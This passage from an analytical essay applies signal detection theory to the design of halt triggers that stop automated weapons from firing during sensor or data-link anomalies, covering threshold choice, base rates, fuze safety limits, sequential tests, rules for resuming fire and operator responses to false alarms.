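For two normal curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at score x is e^(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β* and solving for x gives

threshold = d′/2 + ln(β*)/d′ = 1 + 0.896/2 = 1.45.

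In 10,000 engagements there are 200 anomalies, and the trigger catches 142 of them (71%) and misses 58. It also halts 723 of the 9,800 normal engagements (7.4%), so only about one in six of its 865 halts is true. The total cost is 723 × 1 + 58 × 20 = 1,883, or 0.19 per engagement. The table compares this with other policies.

| Policy | Normal engagements halted | Anomalies caught | Expected cost per engagement |
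| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never halt | 0% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Always halt | 100% | 100% | 0.98 |
| d′ = 2, threshold 1.45 | 7.4% | 71% | 0.19 |
| d′ = 2, threshold 2.95 | 0.2% | 17% | 0.33 |
| d′ = 3, threshold 1.80 | 3.6% | 89% | 0.08 |

The threshold of 2.95 gives the most correct decisions. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues list this goal among alternative rules in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*. This rule ignores costs, so β* is (1 − p)/p, which is 49 here. The resulting trigger is right 98.2% of the time, against 92.2% for the trigger set at 1.45, but costs nearly twice as much because it misses most anomalies. Accuracy is a poor measure of a halt trigger when anomalies are rare, since never halting would be right 98% of the time.

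The last row shows that with a better detector (d′ = 3) and a recalculated threshold, the expected cost falls to 0.08 and about one halt in three is true. At d′ = 2, no threshold can bring the cost below 0.19. Over 10,000 engagements, the better detector reduces the expected cost by the equivalent of about 1,070 false halts, which a buyer could weigh against the price of an upgrade.

Combining independent sources of information can raise d′. In theory, m equally good independent sources multiply the d′ of a single one by √m, so raising d′ from 2 to 3 would take 2.25 times as many sources. O'Brien and Feldman used this relationship in a simulated control task with four gauges, each with a d′ of 0.649, which gave a combined d′ of 1.298. A second sensor that shares a power supply with the first would help less than an independent one, since one fault could disable both.

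### What the base rate does

The next table keeps d′ at 2 and the cost ratio at 20, and recalculates the threshold for three base rates.

| Base rate | Best threshold | Normal engagements halted | Anomalies caught | Share of true halts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 2.61 | 0.5% | 27% | 1 in 9 |
| 2% | 1.45 | 7.4% | 71% | 1 in 6 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 27% | 92% | 1 in 4 |

When anomalies are rare, the best trigger of this quality misses most of them, even though it is a safety device, because catching more would add false halts that do more harm than the extra detections would prevent. Swets and colleagues describe the same difficulty with cracks in aircraft wings. Weighing passengers' lives against the cost of grounding a plane favours a lenient threshold for reporting cracks, but cracks are so rare that even a moderate threshold tends to produce an unworkable number of false reports.

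Leaving the threshold unchanged when the base rate falls can be worse than having no trigger, even if the detector works as well as before. If a manufacturer tunes the trigger for a base rate of 2% and the weapon is then used where the rate is 0.2%, the threshold of 1.45 still halts 7.4% of normal engagements. Only one halt in 53 is correct. The expected cost is 0.085 per engagement, more than double the 0.04 for never halting.

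Similarly, according to Swets and colleagues, manufacturers of early HIV tests chose thresholds for screening donated blood, and those thresholds stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Infections per 100,000 people ranged from 30 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 at methadone clinics. Even if the costs had been the same everywhere, the best critical likelihood ratio would have ranged from about 3,000 for those donors to about 1 at the clinics.

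An explosives detector for luggage is an even more extreme case. It caught 95% of bombs and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless bags. One estimate was that, in normal use, it would raise 5 million false alarms for each bomb it found. Those figures imply about one bomb in 95 million bags.

A similar error can enter when engineers train a trigger. They may build a training set in which half the runs contain an anomaly, since a realistic set would contain very few. A trigger trained on that set might output a 71% probability of an anomaly when the same evidence, at a base rate of 2%, implies only 4.8%. Elkan proves a correction formula, which divides the trigger's odds by the odds of an anomaly in the training set and multiplies the result by the odds in the field. The formula assumes that only the base rate has changed, so the correction will not be enough if the enemy's jammer produces different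 scores from the jammer on the test range.

People who set thresholds by judgement tend to adjust them too little. Botzer and colleagues gave 72 engineering students a simulated quality-control task with adjustable warnings, and told everyone the fault rate and the payoffs. One group also saw how often a warning, or the absence of one, would be right. Across the experiments, no group chose optimal settings, but the group with this extra information came closest. A factory task with small cash rewards is only loose evidence about soldiers, but it supports showing whoever sets a halt trigger what share of halts would be correct at each setting. Whether commanders should recalculate the threshold during an attack also depends on how well they can judge the situation under pressure.

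### When the costs or the base rate are unknown

A designer who can't estimate the costs can cap one error rate and minimise the other. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, and it needs neither a base rate nor a cost ratio. For example, the designer could require the trigger to miss no more than 1% of anomalies. With d′ = 2, the threshold would be −0.33, and the trigger would halt 63% of normal engagements. With d′ = 3, it would halt 25%. If the designer instead capped false halts at 5% of normal engagements, the threshold would be 1.64, and the trigger would catch 64% of anomalies at d′ = 2 and 91% at d′ = 3.

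The second half of the approach matters as much as the first, because a trigger that always halts would meet any cap on missed anomalies. Swets and colleagues found that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high detection rate but no limit on false alarms, and manufacturers were willing to comply. Because the sensors were of moderate quality and the dangers were rare, the systems produced many false alarms.

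If the costs are known but the base rate isn't, a designer could assume an anomaly is as likely as not. Botzer and colleagues call this Laplace's rule. β* then equals C_FH / C_MA, which is 0.05 in the worked example, and the trigger halts 69% of normal engagements. This assumption is a bad one when anomalies are rare. If the true base rate is 2%, the expected cost is 0.68, compared with 0.40 for never halting.

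Under the minimax approach, in the simple form that Botzer and colleagues attribute to the statistician Abraham Wald, the decision maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In a single engagement, halting costs at most 1 and firing costs at most 20, so the trigger would always halt.

Comparing thresholds in this way gives a more useful answer, which is 0.03. At that threshold, the trigger halts 49% of normal engagements and misses 2.4% of anomalies, and the expected cost is 0.49 whatever the base rate of anomalies. Any other threshold has a higher expected cost at some base rate. But if the base rate is really 2%, never halting would have a lower expected cost, 0.40. The threshold of 0.03 is in effect set for a base rate of 26%, which may be far from any rate the weapon will encounter.

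Planners usually know something about the base rate, and using that knowledge greatly reduces the expected cost of the minimax approach. Suppose they are confident that anomalies occur in at most 5% of engagements. The best threshold for the worst case, 5%, is 0.97. The expected cost is then at most 0.31, and at a true base rate of 2% it is 0.22, only slightly above the optimum of 0.19.

### Fuze safety limits as a military cap

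Military engineers already cap the probability of a dangerous error in fuzes, the devices that set off a munition's main explosive charge. A fuze must arm before it can set off the charge, and if it arms too early, it endangers the people handling or firing the munition. *Proving Fuze Safety* (U.S. Army DEVCOM Armaments Center, 2024) lists the highest acceptable probabilities of this error under the American standard, MIL-STD-1316.

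| Phase | Accidental arming | Accidental functioning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before reaching a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

An earlier revision, *MIL-STD-1316E*, has the same figures. According to Ostar-Exel and Picinic (2026), in *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems*, the latest published version is Revision F, from August 2017, and work on Revision G has started. *MIL-STD-1911A* also requires hand-placed munitions to have a failure rate below one in a million before intentional arming.

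According to *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999), a U.S. Navy report, a device that must not arm accidentally more than once in a million opportunities may also have to work up to 99.5% of the time when soldiers want it to. Making the device safer does not normally make it more reliable. MIL-STD-1316 doesn't address reliability, so designers have to meet its safety limit first and then seek reliability within that limit. Accidental arming corresponds roughly to a missed anomaly, since the munition becomes dangerous when it shouldn't be, and a dud corresponds to a false halt.

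The one-in-a-million figure itself can't carry over to a halt trigger. A fuze designer can reach it with independent barriers, because the fuze fails only if all of them fail. Two barriers that each fail once in a thousand opportunities will both fail once in a million, provided that no common cause makes them fail together. A halt trigger has to separate the overlapping scores of normal and anomalous engagements. To miss only one anomaly in a million at d′ = 2, it would have to halt 99.7% of normal engagements. To also keep false halts to 5%, it would need a d′ of 6.4.

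Fuze analysts also place little trust in software. The U.S. Army DEVCOM Armaments Center suggests that an analyst can assume a software-controlled trigger will fail every time, as long as an independent barrier fails rarely enough to keep the whole device within the limit. Under the same assumption, a halt trigger written entirely in software would get no credit in the safety case, and something else, such as a physical lock on firing in certain directions, would have to meet the limit alone.

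The separate limits for each phase are the most useful part to copy. The limit on accidental arming is a thousand times looser in the last part of the munition's flight to a safe distance than in storage. A halt trigger could likewise have a strict cap on missed anomalies along routes that friendly aircraft use and a looser cap elsewhere.

### Too few anomalies to learn from

Suppose a unit has recorded 100 engagements and found an anomaly in two of them. Its best estimate of the base rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. With d′ = 2 and a cost ratio of 20, the best threshold could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.5. The trigger would catch 89% of anomalies at the lower threshold and 30% at the higher one.

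The count of two may be too low, because missed anomalies that do no visible harm can go unrecorded. In the worked example, a unit that counted only true halts would record anomalies in 1.4% of engagements instead of 2%. Swets and colleagues warn that a diagnostic system appears more accurate than it is when its own output helps determine which answers count as correct. Engineers must therefore grade a halt trigger against records that don't come from the trigger.

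The far ends of the score distributions are harder still to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a trigger misses fewer than 1% of anomalies, testers need about 300 anomalies without a miss, which takes about 15,000 engagements at a base rate of 2%. Assuming a bell curve to fill the gap is risky, because a curve with the same average and standard deviation but heavier tails (a Student's t with three degrees of freedom) puts about 100 times as many normal engagements above a score of 4 as a bell curve would.

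Testers can get much more data by creating anomalies, such as by cutting data links or jamming radars. But they can only create anomalies that somebody has thought of, and enemies will try others. Fuze engineers have a similar problem, because showing by testing alone that a failure rate is below one in a million would require testing about three million fuzes without a failure. *MIL-STD-1316E* therefore calls for engineers to calculate the rate and verify it only "to the extent practical", and the U.S. Army DEVCOM Armaments Center concludes that safety depends on the quality of the assumptions in the analysis.

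The best reply to this objection is that the calculation tolerates a fair amount of error. In the worked example, any threshold between 1.0 and 2.0 has an expected cost within 18% of the lowest. Thresholds of 1.0 and 2.0 would be best for cost ratios of 49 and about 7, respectively. A designer who isn't sure whether the true ratio is 7, 20 or 49 therefore has a fairly narrow range of thresholds to consider, and can choose 1.45 without much regret if the ratio turns out to be 20.

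That tolerance has limits. In the earlier escalation example, a different guess about the chance of war made a mistaken shot about 15 times as costly. If the cost ratio rises by that much, from 20 to 300, the best threshold falls from 1.45 to 0.09, at which the trigger halts 46% of normal engagements. Keeping the old threshold would nearly triple the expected cost, making it worse than always halting. When estimates differ this much, a cap on missed anomalies is easier to defend than a threshold based on a single estimate.

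### Lives and missions on one scale

Some critics argue that the cost ratio is meaningless because a life and a completed mission have no common unit. Institutions often act as if they agree. Swets and colleagues observe that no court has ever said how many safe people doctors should confine to prevent the release of one violent patient. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, finds that medical decision makers are often unable or reluctant to reveal the ratio of benefits to harms behind their thresholds, or don't know what it is.

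The standard reply is that any threshold implies a ratio of how bad a missed anomaly is to how bad a false halt is, whether or not anyone has stated it. CREATE (2022), in a report on algorithms that flag airline passengers for extra screening, notes that the scores of dangerous and harmless people overlap however accurate the algorithm is. A committee that refuses to compare lives with missions still has to choose a threshold, and an analyst can work out the implied ratio from it. At d′ = 2 and a base rate of 2%, a 1% cap on missed anomalies is the best policy only if a missed anomaly is about 700 times as bad as a false halt.

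The critics have a good answer to this. If the base rate is 0.2%, the same cap implies a ratio of about 7,000, although the committee's values haven't changed. The committee may never have had a ratio in mind, and may have decided only that people near the weapon are entitled to a certain level of protection, however rarely its sensors fail. The shifting ratio looks inconsistent to a decision analyst, because the military would accept ten times as many false halts to prevent one missed anomaly in one place as in another. Someone who thinks in terms of rights would expect the ratio to shift, because a fixed level of protection requires more false halts for each missed anomaly prevented when failures are rare.

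The implied ratio is useful even to someone who does not accept it as the relative cost of a miss and a false halt. Swets and colleagues argue that openness about costs invites criticism, which can improve a decision. A committee that learns its cap means accepting 700 false halts to prevent one missed anomaly can ask the battery's crew whether they would accept that many false halts, and ask the pilots whether 1% is low enough.

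## Repeated checks, delay and the rule for resuming fire

The calculation of the best threshold for a single decision assumed that the trigger computes one anomaly score per engagement. A real trigger would probably compute a new score every time the radar updates the track, and each new score would be another chance to halt.

### How false halts add up

Suppose a trigger has a 1% chance of a false halt at each check and checks a track 30 times before the battery fires. If the checks are independent, the chance of getting through all 30 without a halt is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, so the trigger halts 26% of normal engagements. Under the same assumption, the threshold of 1.45 from the earlier worked example halts 7.4% of normal engagements if the trigger checks once and 90% if it checks 30 times.

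Raising the threshold fixes this but makes each check miss more anomalies. To keep false halts to 1% of normal engagements over 30 checks, the chance of a false halt per check has to fall to about 1 in 3,000, which requires a threshold of 3.4. With d′ = 2, each check then catches only 8% of anomalies. A lasting anomaly will probably still cause a halt eventually, because it is checked repeatedly, but this takes 12 checks on average, and the weapon may already have fired by then.

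Satellite navigation receivers on aircraft have a similar problem because they repeatedly test the satellite signals for faults. The reference algorithm of the WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup (2019), a joint American and European body, starts from a limit on false alerts for a whole approach or hour of flight. A military buyer could also limit a halt trigger's false halts per engagement, so that a supplier could not meet the limit just by quoting a low rate per check.

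Successive checks are rarely independent, though. Rain that raises the score now will probably still be raising it a second later. *Evaluating Integrity and Continuity over Time in Advanced RAIM* (Milner, Pervan and colleagues, 2020) estimates how many independent checks a series of correlated ones is equivalent to. If 30 checks are equivalent to 10 independent ones, a 1% chance per check halts 9.6% of normal engagements. If all 30 always give the same score, only 1% are halted. The WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup considers a risk limit written for 15 seconds adequate for 150 seconds, because the errors are correlated over time. Engineers would have to measure the correlation in their own weapon's scores, and it could change with the weather or the enemy's jamming.

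Correlation also makes repeated checks less useful for catching anomalies. In the extreme case where every check gives the same score, a trigger that misses an anomaly on the first check will miss it on all 30.

### Requiring several abnormal readings

The simplest remedy is to halt only after several abnormal readings in a row. With the threshold at 1.45, requiring three in a row reduces the chance of a false halt over 30 independent checks from 90% to about 1%. It also raises the average number of checks needed to catch an anomaly from 1.4 to 6.2. Adnan, Izadi and Chen, in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, derive formulas for this delay in factory alarms, where engineers call the technique a delay-timer.

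Hospital monitors use a similar delay. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization for general care units* simulated alarm settings on 94,575 hours of data from 3,430 patients. With the low-oxygen threshold at 85%, a 40-second delay produced 44% fewer alarms than a 20-second delay. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that another 10 seconds of delay might remove 42% of low-oxygen alarms on one ward, but calls this a hypothetical maximum because the data could not show which patients would have got worse. These results suggest that many threshold crossings are brief, at least in hospitals. They don't show how many real emergencies would have triggered a late alarm under the longer delays.

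Counting readings also wastes information. A score of 1.5 counts as much as a score of 6, and a single reading of 1.4 resets the count to zero.

### Wald's sequential test

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, uses the size of every score. After each reading, the trigger adds the logarithm of that reading's likelihood ratio to a running total. With d′ = 2, a score of x adds 2x − 2, so scores above 1 count as evidence of an anomaly and scores below 1 as evidence against one. The trigger halts the weapon if the total rises above an upper limit, clears the engagement if it falls below a lower limit, and otherwise takes another reading.

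For error rates of about 1% each way, the limits are ±ln(99), or ±4.6. If the first two scores are 0.3 and −0.8, they add −1.4 and −3.6, for a total of −5.0. This is below the lower limit, so the trigger clears the engagement after two readings. The test takes about three readings on average, whereas a test with a fixed number of readings would need six for the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average.

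The test assumes that an anomaly is either present from the start or absent throughout, and it ends once the trigger has cleared the engagement. This is a drawback for a weapon because a data link can fail afterward.

### The CUSUM test

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, never clears an engagement for good. It keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

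new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score − k).

The trigger halts the weapon when the total exceeds a limit, h. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that k should be half the rise in the average score that the test is meant to detect, so k is 1 when d′ = 2. In normal conditions most scores are below 1 and the total keeps returning to zero. If the total weren't reset to zero whenever it would go negative, a long quiet period could drive it so low that a later anomaly would take longer to push it past h.

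The table runs the test on ten invented scores, with h = 2.5. The data link fails between checks 6 and 7.

| Check | Score | Score − k | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 4.1 (halt) |

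A trigger that halted on any score above 1.45 would have halted falsely at check 3. One that required three such scores in a row would still not have halted by check 10, because the scores at checks 7 and 9 were just below 1.45. Wald's test would have cleared the engagement at check 2. CUSUM does not halt on the isolated spike, but it halts at the fourth check after the failure.

The next table compares the rules, assuming the checks are independent. The CUSUM delays come from run-length tables published by the software company SAS, and the false-halt figures are approximations based on the same tables.

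| Rule | Normal engagements halted within 30 checks | Average checks to halt once an anomaly begins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One score above 1.45 | 90% | 1.4 |
| One score above 3.4 | 1% | 12 |
| Three in a row above 1.45 | 1% | 6.2 |
| CUSUM, h = 1.5 | 27% | 2.2 |
| CUSUM, h = 2.5 | 4% | 3.3 |
| CUSUM, h = 3.5 | 0.6% | 4.3 |

Reducing false halts still slows detection, but with CUSUM a small added delay prevents many false halts. Raising h from 1.5 to 3.5 adds two checks to the delay and lengthens the average run between false halts from 94 checks to 5,341. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) explains why. When h is measured in units of the log-likelihood ratio, the average run between false alarms is at least e^h, so it grows at least exponentially with h, while the delay grows only about in proportion to h.

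These figures assume that the anomaly raises the average score by 2 and that successive scores are uncorrelated. Either assumption could easily fail on a battlefield. If the anomaly raises the average score by only 1, CUSUM with h = 2.5 takes 13 checks to halt. Correlation affects CUSUM more than it affects a single threshold, because CUSUM is designed to detect runs of high scores. In an example by Bourazas, a moderate positive correlation between successive readings shortens the interval between false alarms from 200 checks to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the previous ones and test only the prediction error.

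### Checks and seconds

The effect of a delay of three or four checks depends on how often the trigger checks and when the anomaly begins. At one check per second, CUSUM with h = 2.5 takes 3.3 seconds on average to detect an anomaly. That is a small part of the minute the Patriot crew had in the Tornado case, but most of the five seconds available to a last-ditch gun. If a fault begins two seconds before the gun fires, the trigger usually won't detect it in time.

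Checking ten times a second would reduce the average delay to a third of a second if the readings were independent. But readings a tenth of a second apart probably share most of their errors, so the gain would be smaller. Adding a second sensor of a different kind may help more than checking more often.

Many faults begin well before the engagement. On the night that USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet, its data link had been out for hours, so a trigger that needed ten checks to detect the fault would have had plenty of time. The delay from repeated checks matters most for faults that begin during the attack, which are likely to include enemy jamming.

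Aviation sets a separate limit on delay. For satellite-guided approaches, the *ARAIM milestone 2 report* requires a warning to reach the pilot within six seconds of the position becoming dangerously misleading. A halt trigger could have a similar limit, counted back from the moment of firing. If no setting meets both that limit and the limit on false halts, the weapon needs a better detector.

Designers also have to decide whether the weapon may fire while the trigger is still collecting evidence. Allowing this exposes friendly aircraft to fire during the detection delay. The alternative is to hold fire for a few readings in every normal engagement, which might suit a loitering munition but uses up a gun's spare time.

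### Different thresholds for halting and resuming

A halt trigger that works without an operator also needs a rule for resuming fire. If the weapon resumes whenever the score falls back below the halting threshold, a score that hovers near the threshold will switch it on and off repeatedly. Factory engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which sets a lower threshold for resuming than for halting. Adnan and colleagues describe hysteresis and a version of the delay-timer in which an alarm clears only after several normal readings in a row.

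The table shows what this does for the trigger with d′ = 2 after a correct halt.

| Rule for resuming | Chance of resuming within 30 checks while the anomaly lasts | Average checks to resume after it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One score below 1.45 | practically certain | 1.1 |
| One score below 0.5 | 87% | 1.4 |
| Three in a row below 0.5 | 0.8% | 6.6 |

Lowering the threshold for resuming is not enough by itself, because even a badly disturbed sensor will probably produce one good score over 30 checks. Most of the improvement comes from requiring the good scores to persist, which delays resuming by about five checks.

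Burak Oktenli's August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute centres on this asymmetry. He proposes that a weapon should lose permission to fire as soon as a mandatory condition fails, and regain it only after valid evidence has persisted, an independent source has corroborated it, an operator has given fresh input, or some combination of these. He gives the example of a loitering munition that has lost its link and its satellite navigation, and argues that one clean position update should not cancel thirty seconds of corrupted data. Navigation engineers in the WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup have adopted a similar rule, readmitting a satellite only after it has gone without a fault flag for a set period, although in 2019 they had not yet decided how long.

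Oktenli also wants each restored permission to be tied to the evidence that justified it, so that the permission lapses if the track, the navigation solution or the software version changes before the weapon fires. This also matters when an operator re-authorizes a shot knowing that the data link is down. The high score that caused the halt will still be there at the next check, so the trigger will halt the weapon again unless the approval covers that known fault. The approval should not cover a second fault that appears afterwards.

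Withdrawing permission at once works well for conditions with a clear yes or no answer, such as whether the link is up, but badly for a noisy anomaly score. If the trigger halts on any score above 1.45 and resumes after three scores in a row below 0.5, a weapon in normal conditions spends about a third of its time halted. If CUSUM (h = 2.5) triggers the halts instead and the rule for resuming stays the same, the weapon is halted about 1% of the time. Oktenli's article does not discuss false halts, but his proposal seems to need a distinction between yes-or-no conditions and noisy scores, because slow recovery makes each false halt last longer.

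He doesn't suggest one recovery rule for every weapon. In an earlier article, published by the Modern War Institute in June 2026, he argued that a system about to take a high-stakes action should hold for a limited time, then abort if authorization has not arrived. His example was a loitering munition near protected civilian buildings, where aborting usually leaves another chance. When operators do answer, how carefully they decide depends partly on how many of the earlier halts were false.

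### An enemy who provokes halts

The anomalies discussed so far are accidental, but an enemy may learn roughly what makes the weapon halt and trigger a halt deliberately. If jamming corrupts the weapon's picture of its surroundings, the halt is correct by definition, even though the enemy wanted it. If the interference only makes conditions look strange and the picture is still reliable, the halt is false. In both cases the enemy chooses when the defence stops firing.

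Provoked halts do more harm than accidental ones because the enemy can choose when they happen. Accidental false halts in 4% of engagements are spread over quiet and busy days, whereas provoked halts can all come during a raid, when there is the least time to review them. A threshold based on the average harm from a false halt is therefore too low if the enemy can provoke halts when they do the most harm.

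Because an enemy can choose when to interfere, the worst-case detection delay is a more sensible guide for engineers than the average. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the work of the statistician Gary Lorden, explains that for a given average run between false alarms, no rule gives the shortest delay for every moment at which a change could begin. Lorden therefore proposed judging rules by their worst-case delay, and CUSUM comes close to the best possible result on that measure. But the theory assumes that scores during an anomaly follow a known distribution, and an enemy who knows the threshold may keep the interference too mild to cause a prompt halt.

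The enemy can exploit a rule for resuming fire whether it is fast or slow. If the weapon resumes quickly, a short break in interference may restore its permission to fire while its picture of the situation is still wrong. If it resumes slowly, a brief disturbance causes a long halt. Oktenli concentrates on the danger of resuming too quickly, and points out that intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. His recovery rule worsens the problem of long halts if it relies only on waiting. Independent corroboration is a better defence, because an undisturbed source can justify resuming early without relying on the one that failed.

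Oktenli wants testers to attack the recovery rule as well as the target classifier, and to plot which permissions the weapon holds throughout the attack. According to his August article, the Pentagon already requires testing against electronic attack and in degraded states, but does not explicitly make this record a standard test result. Such a test would also show how long each disturbance keeps the weapon halted, which a count of halts would not show.

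### The sanctuary objection

A more basic objection is that a sensitive trigger rewards jamming. If the weapon halts whenever its sensors or links degrade, an enemy can jam continuously to create an area where the weapon won't fire. Jamming is also a main reason for wanting autonomous weapons. A former Pentagon official argued in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, that the war in Ukraine had shown AI-enabled weapons to be necessary because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. A trigger that halted under jamming would therefore disable the weapon where its buyers most wanted to use it.

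Oktenli replies that the enemy is already jamming, and that leaving a weapon's full permissions in place doesn't restore the information it has lost. He proposes the reduced mode described earlier, in which the weapon isn't allowed to fire but keeps its other functions. He adds that the weapon could still be allowed to attack some kinds of target if several independent sensors on it agree.

This is a good response for a loitering munition looking for a parked radar truck. The munition can keep watching from outside the jammed area or pass the location to someone else, and the truck will often still be there later. The enemy gains some time but has to keep running a jammer, which others may be able to find and attack.

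The reply mostly fails for a gun with five seconds to stop a missile, because tracking the missile does not stop it and an operator will usually answer too late. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline* argues that in a saturation drone attack, requiring human approval for every intercept can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised weapon fire within fractions of a second. It gives no casualty figures for this comparison, but the lack of spare time for a human decision supports the same conclusion. Oktenli himself says that a short-range defence under saturation attack will need a different recovery rule, but he does not specify one.

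Halting may be the wrong response to a real anomaly. Suppose a track in jammed airspace has a 90% chance of being a missile and a 10% chance of being a friendly jet, the gun would destroy either, and losing the jet would be as bad as being hit. Halting then does nine times as much harm on average as firing. In the earlier cost formula, the cost of a missed anomaly is negative, so no threshold makes halting worthwhile. If the probabilities were swapped, firing would do nine times as much harm on average as halting.

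For the last-ditch gun, the rule for resuming fire therefore matters less than whether friendly aircraft could be in its line of fire. If commanders can keep friendly aircraft out of a sector, the gun can keep firing there under jamming with little risk to them. If jets have to return through the same air as the missiles, as they did on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, the gun needs a sensor that the jamming does not affect. Oktenli's provision for targets confirmed by several sensors is more useful here than the reduced mode, although it works by preserving permission to fire. The trigger can help most by reporting a failed link or IFF while there is still time to redirect the jets or close part of the gun's firing arc.

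## How people respond when most halts are false

In the worked example, only one halt in six was true, even at the best setting for a trigger with d′ = 2. An operator who reviews those halts will notice that most are false and may start approving shots without checking them. The threshold calculation left out this effect because it counted every true halt as preventing a bad shot.

### The trigger and the operator as one system

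A halt prevents a bad shot only if the operator then declines to re-authorize it. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled an automated monitor and its operator as a single detection system, with each watching a noisy channel partly correlated with the other's. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the best detection and false-alarm rates for the machine alone. The paper showed that this threshold is not the best one for the pair, whose performance also depends on how the operator monitors and how busy they are. In *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) give the example of a smoke alarm that reacts to the faintest smoke. It may sound so often that people ignore it, which could leave them in more danger than a less sensitive alarm would.

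An operator's check after a halt adds more when it uses information the weapon did not, such as a radio call or another unit's radar. If a trigger had halted the Tornado engagement and the operator had checked only the screen that already showed a missile, the operator would probably have approved the shot.

With a cost ratio of 20, stopping the weapon is the better choice whenever the probability of an anomaly is above 4.8%. In the worked example, that probability is about 16% after a halt. An operator who accepts that cost ratio should therefore keep the weapon stopped, even though most halts are false, unless the check turns up evidence that is about four times as likely in normal conditions as during an anomaly.

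People may well settle for less evidence than that. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggested that people shift their standard of evidence in the direction an aid advises, but by less than they should.

### Compliance and reliance

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act while there is no alert. An operator complies with a halt trigger by treating a halt as a sign that something is wrong, and relies on it by letting the weapon run unchecked when there is no halt. In theory, false halts reduce compliance and missed anomalies reduce reliance. The loss of compliance after many false alarms is called the cry-wolf effect.

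An operator who ignores a halt leaves the weapon stopped, whereas a controller who ignores a collision warning leaves the aircraft flying towards each other. The danger to friendly aircraft comes from operators habitually approving shots without checking, which most alarm experiments don't measure directly. If the weapon resumes by itself after a set time, a halt is more like an ordinary alarm, because ignoring it is enough to let the weapon fire.

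### What the experiments found

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in half the 80 trials. Some students had no aid, and the others had a spoken alert that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, and the researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

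| Aid | Share of alarms that were true | d′ of student and aid together | Response time when the aid caught a failure | True alarms accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 3.03 | 0.91 s (comparable trials) | – |
| Perfect | 100% | 3.20 | 0.41 s | 96% |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 2.61 | 0.37 s | 100% |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 2.04 | 1.69 s | 93% |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were worse at detecting failures than students with no aid. They also tracked the target poorly while the aid was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. They did not need to check it, because that aid never missed a failure. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses reduced only reliance.

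These results are weaker evidence of crying wolf than they first appear. The students still accepted 93% of true alarms. They took about 1.3 seconds longer to do it, probably because they were checking the gauge first, and a halt is supposed to make an operator check. The students also agreed with 35% of the false alarms. An operator who made the same mistake after a false halt would call off a good shot, which is usually worse than a delay.

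More than half of the alarms in that condition were true, a much higher share than one in six. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) varied the share of true warnings in a preliminary experiment that also had a tracking task. People responded quickly when most warnings were true and usually slowly when few were. When the share was in between, their response times formed two clusters, one fast and one slow. An average response time can hide such a split. If half of a crew's answers take 5 seconds and half take 55, the average is 30 seconds, but half the answers will be too late for a weapon that can wait only 45 seconds.

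Getty and colleagues paid people bonuses for good tracking and fast responses, penalized poor performance, and found that people's strategies were essentially optimal for those payoffs. Slow responses can therefore be sensible. This is a problem for halt triggers because the crew and the pilots face different risks. A crew that fears incoming drones more than hitting a friendly jet could dismiss halts and be acting optimally given its own priorities. Telling that crew to take halts more seriously may achieve little unless its incentives change too.

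Other experiments show that operators don't always learn to ignore a bad alarm, and that a moderate number of false alarms may be worth having. In Joachim Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), people kept responding to uninformative warnings throughout the experiment. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that a ratio of four false alarms to one miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task.

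### Experiments on military aids

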